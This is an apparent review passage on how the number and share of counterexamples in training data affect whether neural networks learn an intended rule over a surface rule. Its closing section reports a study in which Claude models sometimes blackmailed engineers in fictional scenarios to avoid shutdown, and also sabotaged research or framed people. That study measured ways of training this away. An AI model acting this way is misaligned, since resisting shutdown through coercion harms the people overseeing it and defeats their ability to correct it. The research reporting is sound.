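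This result and the one on biographies need not conflict. Hundreds of thousands of biographies take up far more of a model's capacity than a single simple behaviour does, so whether a small share is enough may depend on how much the model has to learn.

It is less clear that a near-constant number of counterexamples would also be enough. Unusual inputs trigger a backdoor, so ordinary documents do little to teach the model the opposite behaviour. But a counterexample contains a feature that thousands of ambiguous examples have taught the network to use, and adding more ambiguous examples strengthens the rule the counterexample is meant to overturn.

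Tong, Zeng and Zhang's experiment with arithmetic prompts is closer to the counterexample question, because its ambiguous examples fit all the competing rules. Both number and proportion mattered, but number mattered more. With an average of four counterexamples and a proportion of 25%, the error was 29%. Raising the number to 16 cut the error to 5%, while raising the proportion to 100% cut it only to 18%. But the argument about gradients does not apply to prompts, so the result may not carry over to fine-tuning.

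### Dose curves plotted by number

Some researchers plot their results against the number of added examples. This suits Liu and colleagues' inoculation method, which adds the examples in a separate stage after the main training, in this case on MNLI. Two of their test sets added a meaningless phrase to the second sentence of each pair, "and true is true" in one set and "and false is not true" in the other. For one network, training on 100 examples from either set closed more than 90% of the gap between its accuracy on that set and its accuracy on ordinary pairs.

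The 100 examples equal less than 0.03% of MNLI, but they made up all of the training data in the second stage, so the original pairs no longer reinforced the network's old rule. Min and colleagues instead mixed 101 sentence pairs with swapped subjects and objects into MNLI, also about 0.03%, and accuracy on similar test pairs reached only 53%. Mixing is only one possible reason for the difference, because the two experiments used different networks and ignoring a fixed phrase is probably easier than tracking who did what to whom. Still, a number of examples that is enough in a separate stage may not be enough when the same examples are mixed into the main training data.

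The number of examples alone does not predict success in these curves either. Liu and colleagues found that further training barely helped with spelling errors or with first sentences padded by repeated phrases. *CURRICULUM* (Chen and Gao, 2022) applied the same method to 36 kinds of language problem, from counting to common sense, with 10 to 1,000 examples per label. A RoBERTa model already trained on several collections of sentence pairs reached high accuracy on about 64% of the problem types but did not improve significantly on 25%.

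High accuracy also did not always mean that the model had learned the intended skill. On a third of the problems, a model that saw only the second sentence of each pair did well, so surface clues in that sentence may have been enough. When Chen and Gao split each data set into easy and hard examples, what the model learned transferred both from easy to hard and from hard to easy on only 22% of the problems.

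### One exposure or a hundred

In *COGS*, Kim and Linzen (2020) varied how often a particular word appears in a network's training data. The network has to translate a sentence into a logical formula that represents who did what. Some words appear in only one role during training. For example, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake", but the test contains sentences such as "The baby liked the hedgehog", where it is the object.

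The original training set had 24,155 examples, including a single example for each of 15 such words. The researchers then raised the number to 100 for each word. They trained five networks of each type, and the average accuracy on the test of new combinations was:

| Network | 1 example per word | 100 examples per word |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 35% | 63% |
| LSTM reading in both directions | 16% | 50% |
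| LSTM reading in one direction | 32% | 54% |

Every kind of network improved when each word's examples rose from 0.004% to about 0.4% of the training data, so even a very small share of examples can have a large effect. But the rest of the training set stayed about the same size, so the number of examples and their proportion both rose almost a hundredfold, and the experiment does not show which of the two mattered.

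The averages also combine very different results. For common nouns that appeared only as subjects in training, the transformer's accuracy on those nouns as objects rose from 31% to 86%. For common nouns that appeared only outside sentences, its accuracy on those nouns as subjects rose from 17% to 83%, while both kinds of LSTM stayed close to zero despite a hundredfold increase in exposure.

Accuracy also stayed near zero on sentences with new structures, such as more deeply nested clauses. Kim and Linzen did not add examples of these structures, so that result doesn't show how many the networks would need.

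The added examples were not strictly counterexamples, because a hundred sentences with "hedgehog" as the subject still fit a rule that "hedgehog" can only be a subject. The networks probably improved because they learned the word better, which is different from giving up a surface rule.

### The Tolerance Principle

The Tolerance Principle's limit of *N*/ln *N* exceptions, described above, is neither a fixed number nor a fixed proportion:

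| Items covered by the rule | Exceptions allowed (*N*/ln *N*) | Share of items |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.8 | 36% |
| 100 | 21.7 | 22% |
| 10,000 | 1,085.7 | 11% |
| 1,000,000 | 72,382 | 7% |

The formula comes from Charles Yang's argument about search time, which assumes that a speaker checks a list of exceptions before applying a rule. In natural language, the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common, the third about a third as often, and so on. With those frequencies, finding a word in a list of *N* words, ordered from most to least common, takes about *N*/ln *N* steps on average. A speaker with a rule and *e* exceptions needs *e* steps before applying the rule to a regular word. Once *e* is greater than about *N*/ln *N*, memorising every word is faster than using the rule.

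Some evidence from infants supports a sharp limit. *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* describes an experiment in which 14-month-olds heard 16 sentences and learned a word-order rule when five of them were exceptions, but not when six were. The Tolerance Principle puts the limit for 16 sentences at 5.8 exceptions.

The same paper, published in 2026, tests the principle on BabyBERTa, a small version of RoBERTa designed to train on the amount of language a child might hear. Each training sentence contained three made-up words followed by the same three words in a different order. Regular sentences swapped the first two words, and exceptions swapped the last two. The researchers trained many models from scratch, varying the number of sentences and the share of exceptions. They used new words to test whether each model assigned a higher probability to the regular order than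 to one that never appeared in training.

Accuracy fell gradually as the share of exceptions rose. None of the six statistical tests found a significant drop at *N*/ln *N*, and models often did well with more exceptions than the principle allows. The number of passes over the data also made a clear difference, although under the principle only the number of different items should matter.

A model could pass the first test without preferring the regular order to the exceptions, because the test compared the regular order with an unseen one. A second experiment compared the regular pattern directly with the exceptions, using strings of 16 binary digits that usually began with 1 and sometimes with 0. Accuracy again declined gradually, with no significant drop at the threshold.

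As with irregular plurals, the model had no better rule to switch to. All the irregular sentences followed the same order, but nothing in the first three words indicated which order would come next, so the model could only learn how common each order was.

For the idealised learner from earlier in this section, the number of exceptions needed to abandon a rule depends heavily on whether a second rule explains them. With two possible labels, listing 1,085 exceptions among 10,000 examples takes about 4,950 bits, while storing all 10,000 labels separately takes 10,000 bits. If those are the only options, the learner should keep the rule and list the exceptions. If a second rule explains every exception and is only 500 bits longer than the first, the learner should switch after 57 exceptions.

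## Does adding more counterexamples always help?

In most of the experiments above, networks follow the intended rule more often as the counterexample rate rises. Two experiments from mid-2026 seem to be exceptions. In one, some small transformers learned the intended rule more often when counterexamples made up 10% of the training data than when they made up 50%. In the other, a language model learned a rule and then lost it, and extra evidence for the rule did not bring it back. Neither result is good evidence that counterexamples do harm or that a lost rule is permanently lost.

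### Better results with fewer counterexamples

Each input in the first experiment was a short list of whole numbers from 0 to 19. The intended rule was whether their sum is odd or even, and the surface rule was whether the largest number is odd or even. For the list 3, 8, 14, 5, 2, the sum is 32 and the largest number is 14, so both rules give "even". Changing the 2 to a 1 makes the sum 31 but leaves 14 as the largest number, so the two rules disagree and the list becomes a counterexample.

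Counterexamples made up 50%, 30% or 10% of the 16,384 training lists. The researchers trained 30 transformers of each kind at each rate, for 15,000 passes. The transformers had one or two layers, with one or two attention heads per layer. A network counted as successful if it ever reached 100% on a conflict test.

| Network | 50% counterexamples | 30% counterexamples | 10% counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
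| One layer, one head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

The one-layer networks with one head behaved as the earlier experiments suggest. In the two-layer networks, the success rate fell as the share of counterexamples grew.

These figures overstate how many networks kept the intended rule, because they count every network that reached 100% even once. The researchers repeated the experiment with stronger weight decay, which pulls a network's weights towards zero during training. At the 10% rate, 21 of the 30 two-layer, two-head networks reached 100%, but 15 of those fell back almost to the surface rule, leaving six (20% of the 30) that settled on the intended rule.

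The results also depend on when training stops. At the 10% rate, the two-layer networks first adopted the surface rule, scoring almost 100% on ambiguous examples and almost 0% on the conflict test. The successful ones began to improve on the conflict test anywhere from a few hundred to more than 10,000 passes into training.

### Shortcut saturation

The researchers explain the result by shortcut saturation. This happens when a network fits the ambiguous examples so well that the counterexamples dominate its training and can push it towards the intended rule. At a counterexample rate of 50%, the surface rule is right only half the time, so the network never reaches this stage.

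To test this, the researchers divided the size of the average gradient on counterexamples by its size on ambiguous examples.

| Network | Counterexample rate | Gradient ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 10% | 8.8 |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10.6 |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 26.7 (median 12.1) |
| Two layers, two heads | 10% | 16.8 |
| Two layers, two heads | 50% | 0.99 |

We would expect a ratio of about 9 from a network that simply follows the surface rule. If it gives the surface rule's answer a probability of 0.9, each counterexample pulls nine times as hard as each ambiguous example, and the two groups pull equally hard in total, as in the earlier calculation for 10,000 sentences. By the same calculation, a ratio of 16.8 means that the counterexamples together pulled about 1.9 times as hard as the ambiguous examples. Learning the intended rule may also partly explain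 the higher ratios in two-layer networks, since the researchers suggest that it further shrinks the gradients on ambiguous examples.

There is a more basic difficulty. The intended rule fits the ambiguous examples too, so they also push the network towards it until the surface rule takes over. Let λ be the counterexample rate, and suppose the network gives the surface rule's answer a probability of 1 − λ. The ambiguous examples are a share 1 − λ of the data and each pulls with strength λ, while the counterexamples are a share λ and each pulls with strength 1 − λ. The total pull towards the intended rule is 2λ(1 − λ). Without a surface rule, every example would initially pull with strength ½, so the surface rule reduces the pull to

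4λ(1 − λ)

of what it would have been. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, derive this factor for a two-layer network. It is 1 at a rate of 50%, 0.84 at 30%, 0.36 at 10% and 0.04 at 1%. In their own experiments with odd-or-even tasks, a more reliable surface feature slowed the learning of the intended rule, although the network still learned it perfectly with 1% counterexamples.

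Saturation therefore gives the counterexamples more influence relative to the other examples, but it shrinks the total gradient towards the intended rule. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a more extreme case where the gradients shrink so much that the network never learns the remaining features. The network may also memorise the counterexamples, as Bayat and colleagues found. Saturation alone doesn't explain why two-layer networks did better at 10% than at 50%.

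### Why the networks failed at 50%

At a counterexample rate of 50%, the largest number does not help predict the label, so the network has no useful surface rule to follow. It fails because it has not learned to tell whether the sum is odd or even. The attention measurements are consistent with this. The two-layer, two-head networks gave the largest number only 8% of their attention at this rate, while the one-layer, one-head networks that followed the surface rule at a counterexample rate of 10% gave it 99%.

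Whether a sum is odd or even is hard to learn because no single number gives a clue to the answer. *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks* (2019) points out that this is true when the inputs are evenly distributed, but that biased inputs can each be informative. The surface feature may have provided a similar clue. When the largest number predicts the label 90% of the time, the network benefits from learning which numbers are odd, which it also needs to know to work out whether the sum is odd or even. In Qiu and colleagues' tasks, the two rules used separate inputs, so learning one didn't help with the other in this way.

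Measurements of the attention heads support this explanation. The researchers scored how well the heads' output separated odd numbers from even ones, on a scale with a maximum of 0.867. The two-layer, two-head networks that succeeded at the 10% rate already scored 0.80 when they were following the surface rule most strongly. The same kind of network scored only 0.29 at the 50% rate.

Limiting the numbers to 0 through 10 made the task easier, and all ten two-layer, two-head networks then succeeded at every counterexample rate, including 50%. So balanced data did not prevent them from learning the task when it was easy enough.

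The other variation had three labels, given by the remainder when the sum is divided by 3. The surface feature was the first number's remainder, which would match the label a third of the time by chance. The table shows the results for two-layer, two-head networks.

| Surface feature matches the label | Counterexample rate | Networks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 33% | 67% | 0% |
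| 15% | 85% | 93% |

The networks failed only when the surface feature was uninformative, and they did best with the most counterexamples. Saturation is a poor explanation for the 85% case. The network can learn that the label probably differs from the first number's remainder, but that leaves two possible answers. If both are equally common, a network using only this clue is right at most 43% of the time, so it can't become confident about either group of examples. It can still reduce its error by learning the numbers' remainders.

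*A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (2023) suggests training a network first on biased inputs, which make the task easier, and then on unbiased ones. Training on biased inputs alone is not enough for the network to learn the rule in general. The 2026 experiment kept the counterexample rate constant during training, so it did not test whether starting with a low rate and raising it later works best.

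The experiment also tested no rate below 10%, which is ten times the highest rate in Warstadt and colleagues' experiment. Without counterexamples, nothing in the data would favor the intended rule. The success rate of two-layer networks therefore probably rises somewhere between 0% and 10% before falling towards 50%, and the experiment measured only the fall.

The surface feature can remain informative even at a counterexample rate of 50%. In Lovering and colleagues' experiments, every counterexample had the surface feature but not the intended one, so an example without the surface feature always had the label 0. The effect of adding layers is uncertain. With three labels and the largest number as the surface feature, the most successful network had one layer and one head and succeeded in 50% of runs, while no two-layer network succeeded in more than 27%.

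*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) reports that balancing data by repeating or giving extra weight to examples from rare classes can make performance collapse during fine-tuning with standard settings. But this result concerns the balance between classes, not between ambiguous examples and counterexamples.

### A language model that loses a rule

The second experiment tracked an 11.5-million-parameter language model over 4,400 steps of pretraining. The researchers gave it openings such as "Sue cried because" and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to "she" or "he" as the next word. The intended rule is to match the pronoun to the name, while the surface rule is to choose "he", the more common pronoun in the web text they used. A girl's name followed by "she" is a counterexample to the surface rule, and a boy's name followed by "he" is an ambiguous example.

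In one run on web text, the model chose "she" for 94% of the test openings with girls' names by step 925. By step 3,500 it almost never did, although the training text still contained the same kind of evidence. The overall training loss showed no sign of the change.

The researchers attribute the loss to low *support frequency*, meaning how often the rule holds in the training text. To measure it, they found each girl's name and checked whether "she" or "he" came first in the next 16 tokens. In TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, "she" came first 1.67 times per 1,000 tokens, about eight times as often as "he". The model kept the rule in all nine runs on TinyStories and in none of the nine on web text.

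The two collections differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of support frequency. The researchers also expected the ratio of supporting to opposing cases to predict which grammatical rules survive on web text. The rank correlation was 0.8 for one amount of training data but −0.5 for the other two, with only three or four rules in each comparison. Their counting method missed many names in the web text, which may partly explain the inconsistent correlations.

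They measured the competition between the two pronouns more finely with a *contrast margin*:

margin = ln(probability of "she" / probability of "he"),

averaged over openings with girls' names. On TinyStories, the average final margin was 3.68, which makes "she" about 40 times as likely as "he". On web text it was −0.52, which makes "he" about 1.7 times as likely. The margin crossed zero within 100 steps of the collapse in accuracy.

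Accuracy depends only on which pronoun is more likely, so it can drop suddenly when the margin changes only a little. On web text, the margin in favor of the rule never rose above about 1.9 in the three runs the researchers examined most closely, so a fall of about two points was enough to reverse the model's answers. On TinyStories, the margin peaked at 14 to 22.

### Removing the evidence for a rule

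The researchers next edited the TinyStories text to weaken a different rule, the use of "an" before a vowel. They changed a share of the correct cases of "an" to "a", so each edit removed a supporting example and added an opposing one. The original text had 485,862 supporting cases and 20,731 opposing ones. If *p* is the share changed, the ratio of supporting to opposing cases becomes

485,862(1 − *p*) / (20,731 + 485,862*p*).

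The table shows the average accuracy of three models trained from scratch on each version.

| Cases of "an" changed to "a" | Supporting cases per opposing case | Accuracy on "an" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.4 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 66.7% | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 75% | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.00 |

The decline is gradual. These models still chose "an" about half the time when opposing cases outnumbered supporting ones by two to one, whereas a model that always chose the more common article before vowels would have dropped to almost zero once half the cases had changed. Individual models varied somewhat around the average, and the three trained with half the cases changed scored 0.76, 0.69 and 0.55. Accuracy on pronouns, negation and irregular past tenses stayed at 0.98 or above in every version, so the edits had not damaged the models' grammar in general.

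These doses are not directly comparable with the counterexample rates in earlier sections, because "a apple" is an error that contradicts the intended rule. The curve shows how much wrong evidence a model can tolerate. Each point comes from separate models that saw the edited text from the start, so the curve doesn't show a trained model losing the rule in response to new data. Reading the table from bottom to top shows that more supporting evidence raises accuracy.

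Editing the pronouns in TinyStories had a similar effect. When the researchers changed "she" to "he" after girls' names in 43.7% of cases, the average final margin fell from 3.68 to 0.27. When they changed every case, it fell to −2.99. They discarded the results for 64.5% because two of the three models had also become worse at choosing between "a" and "an".

### Attempts to restore the pronoun rule

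The researchers tested whether more evidence would preserve the pronoun rule on web text by replacing some neutral text with an equal amount of text in which "she" followed girls' names and "he" followed boys' names. The table gives the frequency of these added passages as a multiple of the frequency of such passages in TinyStories, where the rule persists.

| Added support, relative to TinyStories | "She" per "he" after the added girls' names | Runs that recovered the rule | Average final margin |
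|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 0 of 3 | −0.52 |
| 0.01 times | 37 | 0 of 3 | −0.30 |
| 0.1 times | 358 | 0 of 3 | −0.18 |
| 1 times | 3,565 | 0 of 3 | +0.16 |
| 3 times | 10,691 | 0 of 3 | −0.28 |

The new passages were spread evenly over each run from the start, so these runs tested whether extra support could prevent the loss, which usually began around step 2,800. The researchers then took the dose equal to the TinyStories level and put all of it into either the first 2,400 steps or the last 1,600. Only the late-dose runs tested whether support can restore a rule that a model has already lost. No run recovered the rule in either case. One early-dose run reached 100% accuracy while the extra support lasted, then lost much of the gain after it ended.

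To count as a recovery, a run also had to keep choosing "he" after boys' names. One run with support at the TinyStories level ended at 92% accuracy on girls' names but failed this check because it had started using "she" too widely. It had the highest margin of the three runs at that dose, so the positive average in the table partly reflects a model that had not learned the rule.

The other two runs at that dose scored 17% and 58%, compared with 0% to 17% without added support. Those scores come from only 12 test openings. On a larger test with new sentence patterns, runs with added support scored 8% to 33%, which is stronger evidence that the rule had not recovered.

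The fall in the margin at the highest dose is weak evidence that too much support does harm. The researchers considered a run's margin reliable only if it reached at least 0.5 at some point, and no run at the highest or lowest dose did. Only one of the three early-dose runs met this standard, so the researchers couldn't compare how early and late support affected the margin.

They describe the added support as reaching 450 times the level that sustains the rule. That figure compares two ratios of supporting to opposing examples, 3,565 in the table and 7.9 in TinyStories. Supporting examples were never more than three times as frequent as in TinyStories. The 3,565 ratio is so high because the added names rarely appeared elsewhere in the web text, which left few opposing examples.

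The choice of names is another reason to doubt that rules are easier to destroy than to restore. The researchers added support for only 24 names and tested the model on others, so that it could not pass by memorising the new passages. But when they weakened the rule in TinyStories, they edited the pronouns that followed the test names. The harmful edits therefore taught the wrong answer directly, while the helpful passages worked only if the model generalised to new names. The model may have learned the rule for the added names without applying it to the others, much as Rozen and colleagues' BERT model did poorly on number ranges outside the one it was trained on. A fairer comparison would use a large, varied set of names and test both kinds of edit on names used in neither.

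### Learning the intended rule late

Other experiments show that counterexamples can help even after a network has learned the surface rule. In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained an image network on photographs in which every car carried a small patch. Adding the patch to other images then changed 33.5% of the network's predictions. They continued training the network on a mixture of correctly labelled images, which showed cars without the patch and other objects with it. The share of changed predictions fell to about 10%, and accuracy on cars rose from 48.3% to 80.5%.

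In a control with the same images but no patches on the other objects, the share fell only to about 25%, so much of the improvement came from the counterexamples. The retrained network still relied on the patch more than a network that had never learned to do so, in which the patch changed only 1.2% of predictions. But half of the images in the extra training were counterexamples, whereas the language model was still being trained to predict ordinary web text.

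Late support may have been less effective in the pronoun experiment because the learning rate began to fall at step 3,080 and was declining for more than 80% of the late-dose period. In Pawlak's *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025), image networks trained first on degraded pictures did worse than others even after 160 passes over clean ones, which suggested that the early training had done permanent harm. But resetting the learning rate to its original value when the clean pictures were introduced almost closed the gap. Nobody appears to have tried the same reset with the pronoun rule.

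Longer training might also change the result. Sabatelli (2026), in *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning*, trained networks to reproduce a smooth curve with one section shifted upwards by 0.8. When points from that section made up 15% of the data, the predicted shift reached about 0.65, fell to 0.43 as the network learned the rest of the curve, and then rose towards 0.8. This dip was largest when the section supplied 2.5% of the data and almost disappeared at 40%. One of the four curves tested showed hardly any dip. A researcher who stopped training during a dip would underestimate how well a small share of counterexamples works.

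The pronoun result may also hold for larger models. In Pythia, a family of public language models with saved copies from throughout their training, models with up to 1.4 billion parameters gain and lose the rule in the same way. But the researchers edited training text only for their 11.5-million-parameter model, which is less than a tenth the size of RoBERTa-base. It is unknown whether larger models would need the same amount of support to keep the rule, or would generalise better from the added names.

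## Can data that never contradict the surface rule do the same work?

A designer may be unable to write any counterexamples, or may not know which surface rule to contradict. An alternative is indirect evidence, which is training data that make the intended rule more useful to the network without contradicting the surface rule on the task in question. It can come from a second task or from a different kind of ambiguous example. In one grammar experiment, indirect evidence alone was enough for most networks to learn the intended rule, but it made up half of the training set.

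### A copying task that teaches grammar

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. The surface rule is to move the first auxiliary verb, such as "does", to the front. The intended rule is to move the main clause's auxiliary. Both rules turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" They give different questions when the subject contains a clause with its own auxiliary. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the intended rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" and the surface rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

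Every question in the training data fitted both rules. The networks also had to repeat statements unchanged. Copying doesn't move an auxiliary, so statements with a clause inside the subject can appear in this task without contradicting the surface rule for questions. The researchers kept the questions the same, varied the statements in the copying task, and trained 50 networks on each version.

| Statements in the copying task | Networks that learned the intended rule |
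|---|---|
| None (questions only) | 0 of 50 |
| Only statements without a clause inside the subject | 0 of 50 |
| Only statements with a clause inside the subject | Most |

All the networks scored 100% on new ambiguous questions, so the usual test would not have revealed the difference.

Qin and colleagues explain the result by what the networks need to predict the next word. In "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", each verb comes right after the word it depends on, so a network only needs to look at neighbouring words. A clause inside the subject separates the subject from its verb by a varying number of words, and the network has to track two subjects and two verbs at once. Representing the sentence as a tree of nested phrases is then more efficient. A network that has built such a representation for copying can presumably use it to find the main auxiliary in a question.

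This explanation depends on training the networks to predict every word of each sequence. Qin and colleagues cite earlier work in which transformers learned the intended rule only with that kind of training. A network trained only to output a label might gain less from a second task.

The experiment also resembles the causal test of extractability that Lovering and colleagues proposed, since the copying task may well have made the main auxiliary easier to extract. But Qin and colleagues didn't measure description lengths or a switching rate, and they added no counterexamples, so we don't know how many copied statements have the same effect as one counterexample.

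### Mixing the two kinds of statement

The researchers next combined 50,000 questions with 50,000 statements to copy, and varied the share of statements with a clause inside the subject.

| Copied statements with a clause inside the subject | Result on the conflict test |
|---|---|
| 0% | About 25%, close to guessing |
| 1% | 0% in all runs (the surface rule) |
| 90% | Stable runs end near either 0% or 100% |
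| 99% | Much less likely to follow the intended rule than at 100% |
| 100% | Most runs follow the intended rule |

The first 1%, which is 500 statements or 0.5% of the whole training set, moved the networks from following neither rule to following the surface rule every time, the opposite of what a designer would want. At the other end, replacing 500 helpful statements with 500 of the simpler kind made the networks much less likely to follow the intended rule. None of these statements contradicts either rule for questions.

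The variety of the statements explains part of this. Qin and colleagues counted the distinct sentence structures in the copying task, treating two sentences as having the same structure if they differ only in their words. When all 50,000 statements had a clause inside the subject, the results depended on that count:

- With fewer than five structures, the networks memorised particular sentence patterns and adopted no general rule.
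- With 5 to 20, their conflict scores were unstable.
- With at least 50, they reliably adopted the intended rule.

Networks that had copied statements of only one structure still applied the intended rule to test sentences with the same or a similar structure, but they scored about 25% on very different structures. For networks that had copied statements of five structures, similarity to the training sentences no longer predicted accuracy.

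The researchers then kept the share of statements with a clause inside the subject at 1% and varied the number of different structures within that 1%. Networks again memorised when there were few structures and became unstable when there were somewhat more, but with many structures they adopted the surface rule. Variety seems to make a network learn some general rule, while the more common kind of statement determines which one. Adding a few varied examples of the helpful kind can therefore strengthen the surface rule if the rest of the data favour it.

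### Ambiguous examples that favour the intended rule

In the second task in the same paper, which needs no copying, the network changes a sentence from the past tense to the present, so "My zebra behind the peacock smiled" becomes "My zebra behind the peacock smiles". The intended rule makes the verb agree with the subject, and the surface rule makes it agree with the nearest noun before it. If both nouns are singular or both are plural, the rules give the same answer.

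Sentences with a clause inside the subject can fit both rules here too. In "The keys that unlock the cabinets are here", "keys" and "cabinets" are both plural, so "are" agrees with either. Qin and colleagues varied the share of such sentences from 5% to 95% of a fixed-size training set. The remaining sentences had a short phrase in place of the clause, as in "The keys to the cabinets are here".

At 5%, most networks scored below chance on conflict sentences with a phrase, which means they leaned towards the surface rule, and around chance on conflict sentences with a clause. As the share rose to 50%, most networks succeeded on both kinds. Even 5% is a large share, 50 times the share of counterexamples at which RoBERTa-base adopted the intended rule on one of Warstadt and colleagues' tasks. But RoBERTa-base had been extensively pretrained and saw counterexamples, while these networks were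 trained from scratch without any.

The type of clause also mattered. In some clauses the subject of the sentence does the action ("The keys that unlock the cabinet"), and in others it receives the action ("The keys that the bear uses"). Conflict scores were higher when the training data had more clauses of the first type, but networks trained mainly on the second type also clearly preferred the intended rule.

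Two training sets with no counterexamples, only ambiguous examples, can therefore lead most networks to different rules. Experimenters who add the same number of counterexamples to different base sets may find different switching rates for that reason alone.

### What an average over runs hides

In the mixture experiments, Qin and colleagues trained 50 networks on each mixture and tested each one every 2,000 steps for 300,000 steps. They measured instability as the average change in conflict accuracy from one test to the next:

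instability = (1/*T*) Σ |accuracy at test *t* − accuracy at test *t* − 1|,

where *T* is the number of tests. Suppose there are 150 tests. A network that rises once from 0% to 100% and stays there has an instability of 100/150, or about 0.7 percentage points. A network that jumps between 20% and 80% at every test has an instability of 60 points.

The stable runs all ended at 0% or 100%, and the mixture changed only how many runs became stable and which rule they adopted. When 10% of the copied statements were of the simpler kind, stable runs with different random seeds split between the two rules. More of the other runs oscillated, and these tended to end between 0% and 100%. Some continued to oscillate even as the learning rate fell towards zero. Training loss and accuracy on ambiguous questions were steady and nearly identical across runs.

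An average conflict score can't distinguish these cases. Here are three invented groups of ten networks, each with an average of 50%:

| Group | Final conflict scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Two kinds of network | Five at 0%, five at 100% | 50% |
| Partial learning | All ten at 50% | 50% |
| Oscillation | Five at 20%, five at 80%, changing places from test to test | 50% |

In the first group, chance determines whether a newly trained network learns the surface rule or the intended rule. In the second, every network makes the same number of mistakes. In the third, the result depends on when training stops.

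A smooth dose-response curve can also arise from runs that each switch suddenly. If the share of runs that adopt the intended rule rises from 10% to 50% to 90% as the dose increases, the average score rises in the same way, even though every run scores either 0% or 100%. At the dose where the average is 90%, one network in ten still follows the surface rule on every conflict example. The median can also hide these failures, because it reaches 100% once just over half of the runs do.

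A developer who trains one large model needs to know how likely a single run is to fail, and a few successful runs give little information about that. If a share *f* of runs fails, the chance that *n* runs all succeed is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *f* gives the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with *n* straight successes.

| Runs, all successful | Failure rate that remains plausible |
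|---|---|
| 3 | Up to 63% |
| 10 | Up to 26% |
| 50 | Up to 6% |
| 299 | Up to 1% |

Lovering and colleagues trained three networks per rate. Even if all three had passed at some rate, a fourth might have been more likely to fail than to pass. Their switching rates are still useful for comparing tasks, but they don't give a rate at which any one run can be relied on to pass.

How often runs split into two groups is a separate question. The networks in Qin and colleagues' experiments had a vocabulary of only 72 words, whereas a pretrained model starts with a good deal of grammar. Stability also did not always mean that a network had adopted a general rule, since the networks that copied very few sentence structures were stable too.

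### Learning about a new word at second hand

Indirect evidence worked less well in an experiment with invented words. Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, inserted sentences containing new words into 675,000 sentences from Wikipedia, about 16 million words in all. They then trained a small version of RoBERTa from scratch and tested whether it preferred a grammatical sentence with the new word to an ungrammatical one. The evidence was more or less direct, as in these examples, where "wug" stands for an invented name:

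| Type of evidence | Training sentence | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | "Wug has devoted herself" | "Wug has devoted herself" or "himself" |
| Same structure, different words | "Wug is painting herself" | The same |
| Different structure and words | "Wug judges her work" | The same |

Each training sentence appeared 0, 1, 5, 25, 50, 75 or 100 times in total during training. The researchers tested seven points of grammar, with 600 pairs of test sentences for each.

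Direct evidence generally helped more as it appeared more often, but accuracy rose more slowly for words such as "herself" than for other kinds of agreement, particularly between 25 and 75 exposures. Evidence with the same structure but different words worked for four of the seven points, though more slowly than direct evidence. For the other three, including "herself", the model did not learn the distinction even after 100 exposures. Evidence with a different structure rarely helped.

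In one case, indirect evidence made the model less accurate. The model had to learn that an invented verb takes an object, as in "some trees wugged the car". The indirect evidence consisted of sentences such as "every lion hunts what no prey can wug", in which "what" is the object of the verb. Without seeing any of these, the model already preferred the sentence with an object about 90% of the time, and the more often it saw them, the lower its accuracy fell. Oba and colleagues suggest that it had learned from word order that nothing follows the new verb, which is a surface rule they had not intended to teach.

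Ordinary text also contained useful indirect evidence. What the model had learned about the plural ending "-s" from other words helped it more than 25 sentences about a new noun. The invented nouns normally had no plural ending. When the researchers added "-s" to the plurals, the model matched "this" or "these" to an invented noun with 80.5% accuracy without any exposures to it, compared with 76.2% for unmarked nouns after 25 exposures.

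These exposure counts don't measure how readily a model switches rules, because in most of the seven tests the model had to learn a property of an unfamiliar word rather than give up a rule it already followed. The experiment also used a small model and little text, so larger models may make better use of the same evidence. Still, it shows that a network may not connect two sentences even when a person can easily see how one bears on the other.

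### Training a model to give ethical advice

The closest comparison of direct and indirect evidence in alignment training comes from Anthropic, whose researchers had found that models, including its own Claude models, sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of correcting this in older Claude models. They used three kinds of scenario to measure how often a model would commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

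The most direct approach was to train on new scenarios of the same type. In each, the model had a goal and an unethical way to reach it, and the training reply did not use it. These scenarios resemble counterexamples, because "achieve the goal" and "act ethically" call for different actions. The indirect approach used conversations in which the model advised a user who could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. The model itself had no goal to protect and no action to take.

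| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Unethical option taken |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with ethical reasoning in the reply | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more scenarios | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

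Training on the advice worked as well as training on the largest set of similar scenarios, with about a twenty-eighth of the text. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score on a separate automated audit, which looked for many kinds of misbehaviour in other situations. Training on similar scenarios had not reduced misbehaviour on audits of this kind. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such scenarios, almost never committed blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than later models that Anthropic had trained with broader methods.

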